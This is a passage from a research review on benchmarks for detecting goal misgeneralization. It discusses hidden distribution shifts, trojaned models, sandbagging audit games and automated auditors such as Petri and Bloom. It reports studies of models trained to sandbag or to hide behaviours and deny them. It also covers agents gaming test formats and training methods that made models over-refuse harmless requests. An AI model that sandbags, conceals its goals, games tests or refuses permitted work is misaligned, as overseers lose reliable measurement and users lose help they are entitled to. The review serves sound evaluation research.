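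Finally, the maintainers retire the shift from hidden testing and publish it with its items and scoring code, so that developers can use it for practice. The Monopoly evaluators periodically released small sets of used novelties and tested later agents on the rest. Showing that a method fails on less than a tenth of the population takes 29 shifts, which would use up more than half of their library of about 45 to 50 novelties.

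### Unannounced changes in Monopoly

In SAIL-ON's Monopoly trials, an agent played a series of games against three standard opponents. At some point the game changed and stayed changed. The agent had to signal that it had noticed and keep winning without going offline to retrain.

Some changes rewarded an understanding of the rules. A player normally has to own every property of one colour before building on any of them. In Kejriwal and Thomas's example, Boardwalk, one of two dark-blue properties, turns lime green. Its owner can then build on it at once, which a capable agent should exploit.

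SAIL-ON judged adaptation with two ratios. The first divides the agent's performance after the change by the performance of a non-adaptive baseline agent before it. The second looks only at performance after the change:

task improvement = agent's performance / (agent's performance + baseline's performance)

Suppose the baseline wins 70 per cent of games before the change, and the adaptive agent wins 60 per cent after it. The first ratio is 0.86, however the baseline performs after the change. If the baseline drops to 30 per cent, the second ratio is 0.67, and the agent has adapted well to a difficult change. If the baseline also wins 60 per cent, the second ratio is 0.5, and adaptation gave no advantage. Running a baseline under the sealed shift therefore helps distinguish a difficult shift from a failure to generalize.

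*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one team's results from tests by an evaluator that DARPA funded separately. Without novelty, the agent won 76.5 per cent of its games. The table shows the percentage results after a change.

| Type of novelty | Detection: easy / medium / hard | Games won: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| New classes of object | 40 / 47 / 48 | 71.1 / 64.9 / 28.9 |
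| Changed attributes, such as colour | 90 / 90 / 75 | 70.5 / 94.4 / 61.5 |
| Changed representation, such as board layout | 52 / 32 / 32 | 75.0 / 78.1 / 81.6 |

The unweighted average of the nine win rates is 69.6 per cent, only 7 points below normal play. On hard new classes of object, however, the win rate fell to 28.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that four equal players would each win. The best competing agent won 43.2 per cent in that condition. Because an average can hide such a drop, hidden shifts need separate scores, just as known ones do.

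Under medium and hard changes of representation, the agent won slightly more often than in normal play, although it noticed only about a third of these changes. Holder and colleagues conclude more generally that coping with a novelty doesn't depend directly on detecting it, because some agents' strategies don't rely on what changed. A benchmark for misgeneralization should therefore score what a system does under the shift, even if the system can also report that something is wrong.

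Agents could still exploit the test's format when the shift was hidden. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues report in *OpenMIND* that false alarms helped their agent's detection score. SAIL-ON counted a detection as correct if the first alarm came after the change. In a 40-game series with a change from game 10 onwards, a single alarm at a random game would have a 31 in 40 chance of counting as correct. When Musliner and colleagues removed a partly random detector from their agent for one game, both its false alarms and its correct detections fell. SAIL-ON reported false alarms separately, but trials without any change would expose this strategy more clearly.

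### TrojAI's sealed models

NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for TrojAI, about half of them with trojans. They typically split the models for each detection round into a public training set, a sealed test set and a further sealed holdout. The sets came from the same collection, so teams could learn from the public models what kinds of trojan to expect, and the type of shift was largely known even though the sealed models were secret.

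Reese and colleagues distinguish *over-fitting* to particular models from *over-specialization* to a round, which closely matches the distinction between overfitting to the sample and overfitting to the shift. In the fourth round, the detectors they examined did not do significantly better on the test models than on the holdout, so repeated scoring had caused little visible over-fitting to the test models.

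Over-specialization was a bigger problem. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's third-round detectors did well on the third round but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and tolerably on the third, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But by then the team had worked with public models from those earlier rounds. The only way to test detectors on conditions their developers had not seen is to run older detectors on newer rounds, and that team's second- and third-round detectors did poorly on the fourth.

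Changing the strength of the trojans had mixed effects on detection. In one round of language models, detectors from four teams perfectly separated trojaned from clean test models, but the worst of the four fell to roughly chance on models whose triggers worked less reliably. In another round, on question answering, most detectors did only slightly worse. The drop in the language-model round doesn't reliably measure over-specialization, because weak trojans may be harder for any detector to find and the comparison included only a dozen weakly trojaned models.

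In later rounds, NIST released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned, to encourage more general detectors. This partly hides the type of shift as well as the test items, because developers can learn little from two examples about how trojans may vary.

A separate 2024 competition on identifying triggers shows how easily designers can hide test items without hiding their type. Its organizers disclosed 12 of the 16 triggers in an image classifier and kept four secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Four of the disclosed triggers were also everyday objects, including a fork and an apple, so entrants already knew the kind of trigger to look for.

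### A private set unlike the public one

The ARC organizers concluded that keeping test items secret was not enough, so in ARC-AGI-3 they made the private tests differ more from the public ones. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The private games are harder, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. Developers know the format and design principles, but not most of the kinds of game in the private sets.

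The organizers also tested whether preparation for known games carries over to others. They hired researchers to build *harnesses*, software that gives a model strategies and tools, around three of the public games, then ran them on the full public set. The results differed sharply between games. With one harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't generalize to unseen games. But neither game is among the three it lists for development, so the example suggests uneven transfer rather than none.

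The official leaderboard therefore excludes harnesses made for the benchmark and gives every model the same short prompt. A company could still have trained its model on similar games. A low private score does not measure overfitting to the public games, because the private games are harder as well as different. Separating the effect of overfitting from that of difficulty would require private games as hard as the public ones, or reference systems whose developers had never seen the public games.

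### Looking for an undisclosed problem

Auditing exercises apply the same idea to people who inspect models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five language models, some of which it had trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, on certain tests. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models. It knew to look for sandbagging, but not which models did it, on which tasks, or how the red team had trained them.

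A referee enforced the rules, and a practice game checked the barriers between the teams. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to every sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent to every harmless one, and support its accusations with evidence the referee could follow.

After up to 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. The referee did not tell the team its results between the phases.

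Both teams then learned the answers and tried further methods, some of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues do not count this as strong evidence that the blue team could have won, because finding a working method is easier when the answer is known. The same reasoning supports freezing methods before a sealed shift is opened. However, the game cannot provide reliable error rates because it had only one blue team and so few models.

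In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the search and greatly expanded it. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools. The agent didn't know the behaviours, but the developers of its tools did. To limit the effect of that knowledge, they developed the tools on 12 models that covered six of the behaviours and had only the milder of two kinds of training against confession.

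The best tool raised the agent's overall success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 per cent. Among models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, the rate reached 86.6 per cent for those with the milder training and 82.6 per cent for those with the harsher training, which the developers had held back. Gains were much smaller on models trained on example conversations. These models are probably harder to audit. Overfitting to the shift is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 12 development models included some trained this way.

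Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data and the agent, so others can check the results and build on them. But all 14 behaviours are public, so a tool developed on AuditBench will need to be tested on behaviours its developers don't know.

### Objections and safeguards

Outsiders cannot check a secret test for mistakes. Holder and colleagues consider it essential to hide the novelties, but acknowledge that doing so made SAIL-ON's results difficult for reviewers to verify. Participants also had trouble identifying mistakes, and Musliner and colleagues include the question "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" in their list of lessons.

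Releasing everything afterwards allows others to find such mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the maintainers left the test unchanged once they saw the results. They can prove this by publishing a *commitment* before developers submit their systems. The commitment is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that contains the shift, the items and the scoring rules. Anyone can later hash the released file and check that the codes match. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise a developer could hash likely descriptions, such as "the coin moves", until one matched. Maintainers must also release the file behind every commitment, or they could commit to ten tests and reveal only the most convenient. A hash doesn't show whether a test is any good, so an outside reviewer should examine the test under a confidentiality agreement before it runs.

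Secrecy also gives power to whoever owns the test. The owner decides which failures count and who may take part, and may have a commercial or institutional interest in the outcome. Dividing the work among three groups reduces this power: one can design a pool of shifts, a second can draw from it and run the systems, and a third can settle disputes. SAIL-ON's firewall, NIST's role in TrojAI and the referee in the sandbagging game each cover part of this arrangement. The custodian should also publish a list of everyone who had early access.

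Some leakage is unavoidable. Testing a commercial model through its developer's servers sends the sealed material to the developer, which is why the ARC organizers call one of their hidden sets only semi-private. A custodian can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but companies may refuse to hand over their most valuable models. If they do, it is prudent to retire a shift after one round of testing on their servers. Over many rounds, developers may also learn the designers' habits and begin to infer the generating rule. Bringing in new designers from time to time would make knowledge of those habits less useful.

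A hidden shift may also be unfair or irrelevant, and a system that fails such a test has not necessarily learned the wrong goal. Publishing the family of shifts in advance, as SAIL-ON did with its eight types, lets developers and critics argue about relevance before anyone has a score to defend. But developers can then train on the whole family, so the result supports claims about new members of that family and is weaker evidence about changes outside it.

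Designers can check that a test is fair before running it. ARC-AGI-3 includes a game only if at least two of ten people completed it on first contact. The rules of the sandbagging game required each sandbagging model to score at least 10 points higher on some task when given a password, which proved that it had the ability it was hiding. For a misgeneralization benchmark, the custodian could train one system directly on the sealed shift to see whether the task is possible under the new conditions. Even then, a frozen system may fail because it lacks the skill, so the custodian should also check whether a little tuning brings the skill out before attributing the failure to a wrong goal.

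## Procedurally varied test suites

A sealed shift loses most of its value once developers have seen it, and people can invent only a limited number of shifts. A *generator*, a program or model that produces test cases from adjustable factors, can supply new tests for every evaluation. The benefit depends on how the new tests differ from earlier ones.

### Seeds, values, combinations and factors

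In CoinRun, a random seed determines every choice the level generator makes. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. These properties are the generator's factors. In a test of a language model, the factors might be the wording of a request, the user's persona and the tools the model can use. Anything that is not a factor stays the same in every case, like the coin's position at the far right of each CoinRun level.

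| What is new in the test | Example for CoinRun | What a developer who knows the generator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Another level with the usual settings | Generate any number of similar levels |
| Value of a factor | Sections longer than any in training | Train on a wider range of lengths |
| Combination of values | The length of a hard level with the obstacles of an easy one | Train on many combinations, but perhaps not all |
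| Factor | A coin that moves | Guess |

New seeds only test for overfitting to the sample. New values of a factor create a distribution shift, but developers can prepare for it because they know which factor will vary.

A suite can partly test an unknown shift by combining known factors in new ways. Six factors with ten values each have a million combinations, and a model can cope with each change separately but fail when they occur together. On UrbanCars, for example, the standard model's accuracy loss when both proxies were misleading was far larger than the sum of its losses when only one was. Developers who have the generator can still train on random combinations, so the test is only partly unknown to them. A new factor is a stronger test because the public generator never produces it.

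### Training levels needed for new seeds

To measure how much variety agents need, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels and on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new seeds. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a small network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
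|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The number of training levels needed to do well on new ones depends on the network as well as the game. The deeper network solved 90.9 per cent of new levels after training on 2,000, about the same as the small network with an unlimited supply. In a separate maze game, the gap between performance on training levels and new levels closed only at around 128,000 training levels.

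*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to 16 games. Its benchmark, Procgen, varies the layout of each level, the images used, and where and when objects appear. Agents had to train on up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Because such experiments require a lot of computation, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels of each game and testing on the full range.

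Agents trained on levels that always came in the same order learned almost nothing about the game in general, although their competence at the first several levels of most games looked like progress. Randomizing the order exposed this.

All these tests use new seeds, so they can't show what goal an agent has learned. The agents that ran past the moved coin had trained on 100,000 levels, far more than the deeper network needed to cope with new ones, but the coin's position did not vary across those levels.

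### A small share of moved coins

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of training levels, or 2,000 levels in their standard training set of 100,000, agents reached the end without the coin far less often. Larger shares reduced these failures further. They also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it somewhat less often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

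In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the goal, a piece of cheese, more gradually. They trained agents with the cheese in a region of the upper right corner and enlarged that region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to break the location proxy. A benchmark designer therefore cannot assume that a little variation in a factor will break a proxy based on it.

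### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Developers can move coins deliberately only if they already suspect the proxy. If they don't, the levels that separate it from the intended goal may be too rare in random training to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method that searches for such levels by looking for high *regret*:

regret on a level = best achievable return − the agent's return

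Ordinary training maximizes the agent's average return over a fixed distribution of levels. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses levels on which the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. If a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, its regret is high whenever the cheese is somewhere else. The adversary then chooses more of those levels, even if they were rare at first.

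An adversary that selected only for low returns would choose mazes where the cheese is walled off. No agent can score in these mazes, so training on them teaches nothing. Their regret is zero, so a regret-based adversary leaves them out. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the low-return objective, the resulting agents were not competent on any levels.

They also prove that if training brings worst-case regret within ε of its minimum, the agent's average regret is at most ε on *every* distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. The minimum is zero because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly. Unlike the earlier result for ordinary training, this bound does not depend on α, the share of distinguishing levels in training.

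The proof assumes an adversary that can find the worst levels, but real algorithms only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two, which both store up to 4,096 high-regret levels and train the agent on them. The simpler one, PLR⊥, finds candidates by drawing levels at random from the generator. ACCEL also edits levels that the agent has just trained on, so one useful level can produce many similar ones. It edits a level by making 12 small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

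Both algorithms require the best achievable return on each level. The practical version of each substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, another version calculates the true maximum, which was possible only because the mazes were simple.

The experiments used three maze tasks and values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, as well as 0 and 1. In the task with cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent distinguishing levels, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent, and some with less. ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three tasks at every positive α, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

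The practical version of ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. Test levels had ten keys but three chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return on these levels by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible return on a level is 2.9, the agent's current return is 1.5, and the highest return it has achieved is 1.6. The true regret is 2.9 minus 1.5, or 1.4, but the estimate is 1.6 minus 1.5, or 0.1, so the adversary passes over a level that would have corrected the agent's goal. ACCEL's ability to edit levels probably made this worse by multiplying levels whose regret it had overestimated relative to the useful ones.

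Success also depended on which levels the generator could produce. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests, so ACCEL could not create distinguishing levels when α was 0. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed these edits, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0.

However, someone had to write those edits. In the keys-and-chests task, the edit switched at random between few keys with many chests and many keys with few chests, which is exactly the difference between the training and test levels. The adversary can make a rare level common, but it cannot add a factor the generator lacks. It also needs a correct reward on the levels it finds, which may be hard to guarantee in unusual situations.

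### Agents that learn the generator

Once a generator is public, developers can train on its output, and the generator becomes a known shift. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, measured how much agents trained this way depend on the generator. They studied the human-designed levels of four arcade games and wrote a level generator for each game. At the highest difficulty, a generator could produce up to about 10²⁴ different levels.

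They trained agents either at maximum difficulty throughout or on levels that became slightly harder after each win and slightly easier after each loss. For each game, the table shows the average score, as a percentage of the maximum, of the agent that did best on the hardest generated levels. The last column is the average over five human-designed levels.

| Game | New generated levels | Human-designed levels |
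|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 57 | 0 |
| Zelda | 66 | 29 |
| Boulderdash | 28 | 14 |
| Solarfox | 63 | 64 |

In Frogs, the agent won 57 per cent of new generated levels but never won a human-designed one. Testing only on new generated levels would not have revealed this failure. In Solarfox, the agent's skill carried over fully to human-designed levels, although that result comes from a single training run.

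Justesen and colleagues looked for an explanation by generating 1,000 levels of each game and mapping them alongside the human-designed ones. In Boulderdash, every human-designed level lay far from the generated levels, because people had left regular open spaces where the generator made caves. One human-designed Frogs level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four were close to a small group of generated levels, and the agent failed on those too. A map like this can reveal what a generator leaves out, but it can't be used to prove that the generator covers everything important.

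In Zelda, an agent trained on four human-designed levels scored 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth, while the agent trained on an endless supply of generated levels scored 0.88. Both scores are poor, but the comparison suggests that designers should include some hand-made cases in a generated benchmark, preferably made by people who did not write the generator.

### From templates to written scenarios

Early test generators for language models filled in templates. GSM-Symbolic, released by Apple researchers in 2024, turned 100 questions from the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models of the time had scores that varied between versions of the same questions and were usually lower than on the originals. Adding a plausible but irrelevant statement lowered scores much more, by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model. Those models are now obsolete,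 but their scores show how much more a test can reveal by adding a new factor, such as the irrelevant statement, than by changing the values of existing ones, such as names and numbers.

Later generators use a language model to write each case. *ManagerBench* (2025) tests whether models choose harmful options over safe ones. It combines 11 domains, 8 kinds of harm to people and 4 incentives for the model, and language models write a story for each of the 352 combinations. People rated the stories' realism 4.0 out of 5 on average.

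Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the test generation. A person writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore (unlike a seed in CoinRun, which is just a number). An auditor model turns the instruction into a scenario, plays the user, simulates the results of any tools and adapts to the tested model's replies. A judge model then scores the transcript. At the first release, Anthropic reported testing 14 models with 111 seed instructions. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

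Unlike Petri, which explores many behaviours, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour in depth, in four stages. A model first analyses a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts. It then generates scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, including a user, a system prompt and an environment. It plays out these scenarios with the tested model, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is usually the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

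### Whether generated audits measure the right thing

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models with known behaviour. They used system prompts to give a model ten unusual tendencies, such as flattery or increasing enthusiasm, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model also showed at a high rate. This is good evidence that Bloom detects a behaviour when it is present. But the researchers used the same description to produce each tendency and to tell Bloom what to look for, so the experiment doesn't show that Bloom would find a behaviour its users had described imperfectly.

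The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes, which may have raised the correlation.

People can also check the scenarios directly. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators reviewed 160 of 960 automatically generated scenarios for correct labels, realism and suitable tools. They agreed on whether a scenario passed in 147 cases, and at least one of them noted a specific problem in 13. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) has people review every machine-written scenario before it enters the benchmark. It also mixes scenarios from Bloom and Petri with hand-written ones, which reduces its dependence on any single generator.

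Realism is harder to achieve. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose the audit half the time. It chose ordinary Petri audits in only 4.6 per cent of pairs. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8 per cent. Some situations seem artificial however well the auditor presents them. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, these materials alone left the rate near zero, and rewriting the scenario as well raised it to 19.3 per cent.

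Making a scenario more realistic can also change what it measures. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes rewritten seed instructions and a filter that rejects implausible actions by the auditor. After these changes, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. The developers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities for such actions, which now came later and amid more routine material. The lower scores therefore did not necessarily reflect better behaviour.

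### Variety and repeatability

A model that writes test items freely still produces some kinds more often than others. Gupta and colleagues asked several models to write political questions for a test of bias. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The choice of generating model is therefore a separate factor in a benchmark, even if the designers don't list it.

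Refusals by the generating model can leave gaps in coverage. For ManagerBench, Claude Sonnet 3.7 occasionally refused to write examples, but only for scenarios in which the AI's incentive was to secure a backup or migration of itself. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), refusals by GPT-5.6 as auditor left two sets of harmful-compliance tests with results from only one experimental condition, so the main analysis excluded them. Such gaps are systematic because a safety-trained generator is most likely to refuse the cases that a safety benchmark most needs.

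Bloom's results are fairly repeatable when its settings stay the same. Gupta and colleagues generated three sets of 100 transcripts for each of 16 models and four behaviours, and the share of high scores usually varied little between sets. Individual scenarios were less stable. Some always or never brought out the behaviour, but others brought it out in some repeats and not in others.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. When GPT-5 ran the scenarios designed to reveal growing enthusiasm, the altered model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about 6 points when other models ran them. Gupta and colleagues also measured how consistently Bloom ranked models' bias towards themselves, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Rankings agreed moderately when conversation length changed (0.63), but much less when the evaluator's reasoning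 effort changed (0.38). Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased model in nearly every configuration, which makes that result more trustworthy than any single ranking.

Anthropic notes that Petri's average score for a behaviour depends on how many seed instructions could bring it out, which is largely arbitrary. Adding 50 harmless situations would improve every model's average even if the models' behaviour stayed the same. Petri scores are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same set of instructions than for estimating how often a model misbehaves in use.

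Generating fresh transcripts also doesn't keep the shift unknown. Petri's seed instructions are public, and so are Bloom's code and the settings for its published benchmarks. The next official set will contain new scenarios, but they will come from the same behaviour descriptions and often from the same generating model.

### Why a thousand cases are not a thousand tests

Suppose a generator has five factors with four values each and produces one case for each of the 1,024 combinations. If each factor's effect on a model's expected score doesn't depend on the other factors, then 16 numbers determine all 1,024 expected scores: a baseline and three differences for each factor. If each pair of factors can also interact, 90 more numbers are needed. Having many cases makes the estimates of these numbers precise but provides no information about a sixth factor.

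For an unknown shift, the relevant sample size is closer to five, the number of factors, than to 1,024. If the five factors were drawn at random from everything that could change, a method that handled all of them could still fail on up to 45 per cent of such factors, at 95 per cent confidence (since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05). Designers don't draw factors at random, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

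Clustering makes even the average over known factors less certain than it looks. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare several ways of filtering training data, with 1,500 audits for each. These consisted of 100 seed instructions for each of 15 failure modes, and the paper warns that they are not independent because scores cluster by failure mode. If results from the same failure mode have a correlation of ρ, the 1,500 audits are worth

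1,500 / (1 + 99ρ)

independent ones. That is about 138 if ρ is 0.1, and 30 if ρ is 0.5. With ρ at 0.1, the correct margin of error is more than three times the naive one. This matters here because the average scores after filtering differed from the original model's by only 0.09 to 0.22 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

The same caution applies to variations on a single scenario. At one of Bloom's diversity settings, a set of 50 cases consists of ten scenarios and four altered versions of each. Petri 2.0 produces 1,086 scores for each model by combining 181 seed instructions with two auditors and three judges. The extra judges reduce scoring errors, and the second auditor shows how much the results depend on the auditor. Only more seed instructions add new situations, and they test an unknown shift only if they differ from the existing ones in ways developers have not prepared for.

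## When automated researchers or the tested model adapt to the benchmark

AI agents can now develop methods for a published benchmark, and they can try far more ideas than a human team would. The model being tested can also adapt if it recognizes the test and behaves differently during it. Both can happen even if the test items never leak.

### Agents that optimize safety benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Each team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote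 the code and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned on a forum and a leaderboard.

For each failure, the agents optimized three to five scores at once, drawn from public benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names and what each one measured, but the evaluator never showed them the test items. The shifts were therefore known and the items secret. The evaluator converted each score into the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

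share of gap closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

A method's overall result was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third gets 40 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57. A method that closes none of the gap on at least one benchmark gets zero overall.

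Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen once in 1,024 attempts. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced misbehaviour in Petri's simulated conversations for almost every failure, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

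An agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model fees, so a full run by a team of five costs under $1,000, plus the cost of training compute. On the seven failures for which human researchers had proposed methods, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the 28 researchers, who could not test or revise their ideas. But it suggests that a benchmark with a known shift could lose much of its value within days of release, at least for small models.

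### Optimizing one benchmark instead of several

Agents can overfit a benchmark without seeing its test items, although Chen and colleagues argue otherwise. The evaluator returned a score on every benchmark for each method it tested, which gives far more information about the items than the one-bit feedback that Bertran and colleagues found sufficient. The winning method is also the best of roughly 150, so its score includes some luck. With about 200 test items, the average for these benchmarks, and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 3.5 points. If the 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be around 9 points above that method's true accuracy.

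Overfitting to the shift was much larger. In a follow-up experiment, one team optimized only for Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. Its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap there. On a second prompt-injection benchmark the method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9 per cent.

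Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimizing for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3 per cent of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2 per cent on JailbreakBench and 79.2 per cent on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks the team had not optimized for. Every team's average score was within 3 points of the untrained model's. The benchmarks' difficulty is unlikely to explain these small changes, since the agents that optimized for StrongREJECT made large gains on it.

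Many of the agents' methods simply taught the model to refuse more. A separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests, and these rejected methods scored much higher on the benchmarks than the accepted ones. They closed 80.1 per cent of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 28.6 per cent for accepted methods, and 95.2 per cent on StrongREJECT, compared with 43.1 per cent. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests. A benchmark made up of harmful requests cannot distinguish a model that refuses harmful requests from one that refuses everything, just as the original CoinRun levels could not distinguish an agent that sought the coin from one that headed for the right-hand end.

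The main study used the same kind of agents and training budget but required progress on several benchmarks, and its gains did carry over. Requiring progress on several benchmarks therefore seems to explain much of the transfer, which fits the earlier finding that models trained on many false correlations coped better with new ones. Chen and colleagues recommend that agents optimize for as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which single benchmark would lead to a general solution.

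### How far the held-out benchmarks reach

Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the optimized ones, but on a different distribution. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so a held-out test for one would not include the other. This is a sensible way to check whether a fix works beyond its original test, but it limits the benchmark to closely related shifts, so the ten successes provide little evidence about failures with other causes.

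Some of the held-out tests are very similar to the benchmarks that the agents optimized. The power-seeking test uses other games from the same collection of text adventures. The privacy test is the part of an optimized benchmark that covers a data-protection law, which was left out of the agents' scores. The prompt injection test is more demanding because it moves the model into an agentic setting with tools.

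A fix can also cause harm elsewhere. On UrbanCars, removing one proxy made models rely more on another, and Chen and colleagues note that correcting one alignment failure can worsen another. The main experiments checked for side effects only with three tests of general ability, and a score could drop by roughly 11 to 13 points without failing the check. Scores on following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

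Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmarks to choose methods for the Petri audits and the tests on larger models. They took the top three methods on each leaderboard and carried forward the one with the best held-out score. This made the held-out benchmark validation data, as they acknowledge, and left the audits as the independent test. Choosing one method out of three conveys at most 1.6 bits of information, so any inflation of the chosen method's held-out score is probably small. The choice does not affect the ten held-out successes, which are results for the top method on each leaderboard.

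The paper is inconsistent about whether the agents were told of the held-out benchmark. The main text describes a briefing that never mentions it, but an appendix lists, among the briefing's contents, a note that a separate, unseen benchmark would test generalization again. Such a note might encourage agents to look for general methods, but it would not reveal which shift to expect.

The audits hint at when further optimization stops being useful. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard, with 100 audits each. The table gives the average severity of misbehaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

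| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement in audit results came in the lower half of the leaderboard. In the upper half, benchmark scores kept rising but audit results barely changed, which is consistent with overfitting to the known shifts. Alternatively, small models may have reached the limit of how safely they can behave, or audit results may still have been improving, but more slowly. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle it.

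An audit stops being independent once agents optimize for its score. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 generated training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri scores as its objective. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version's alignment score reached 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Both figures come from audits of the ten failures the agent was working on, so they do not show that the two models are similarly safe in general.

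### Cheating by automated researchers

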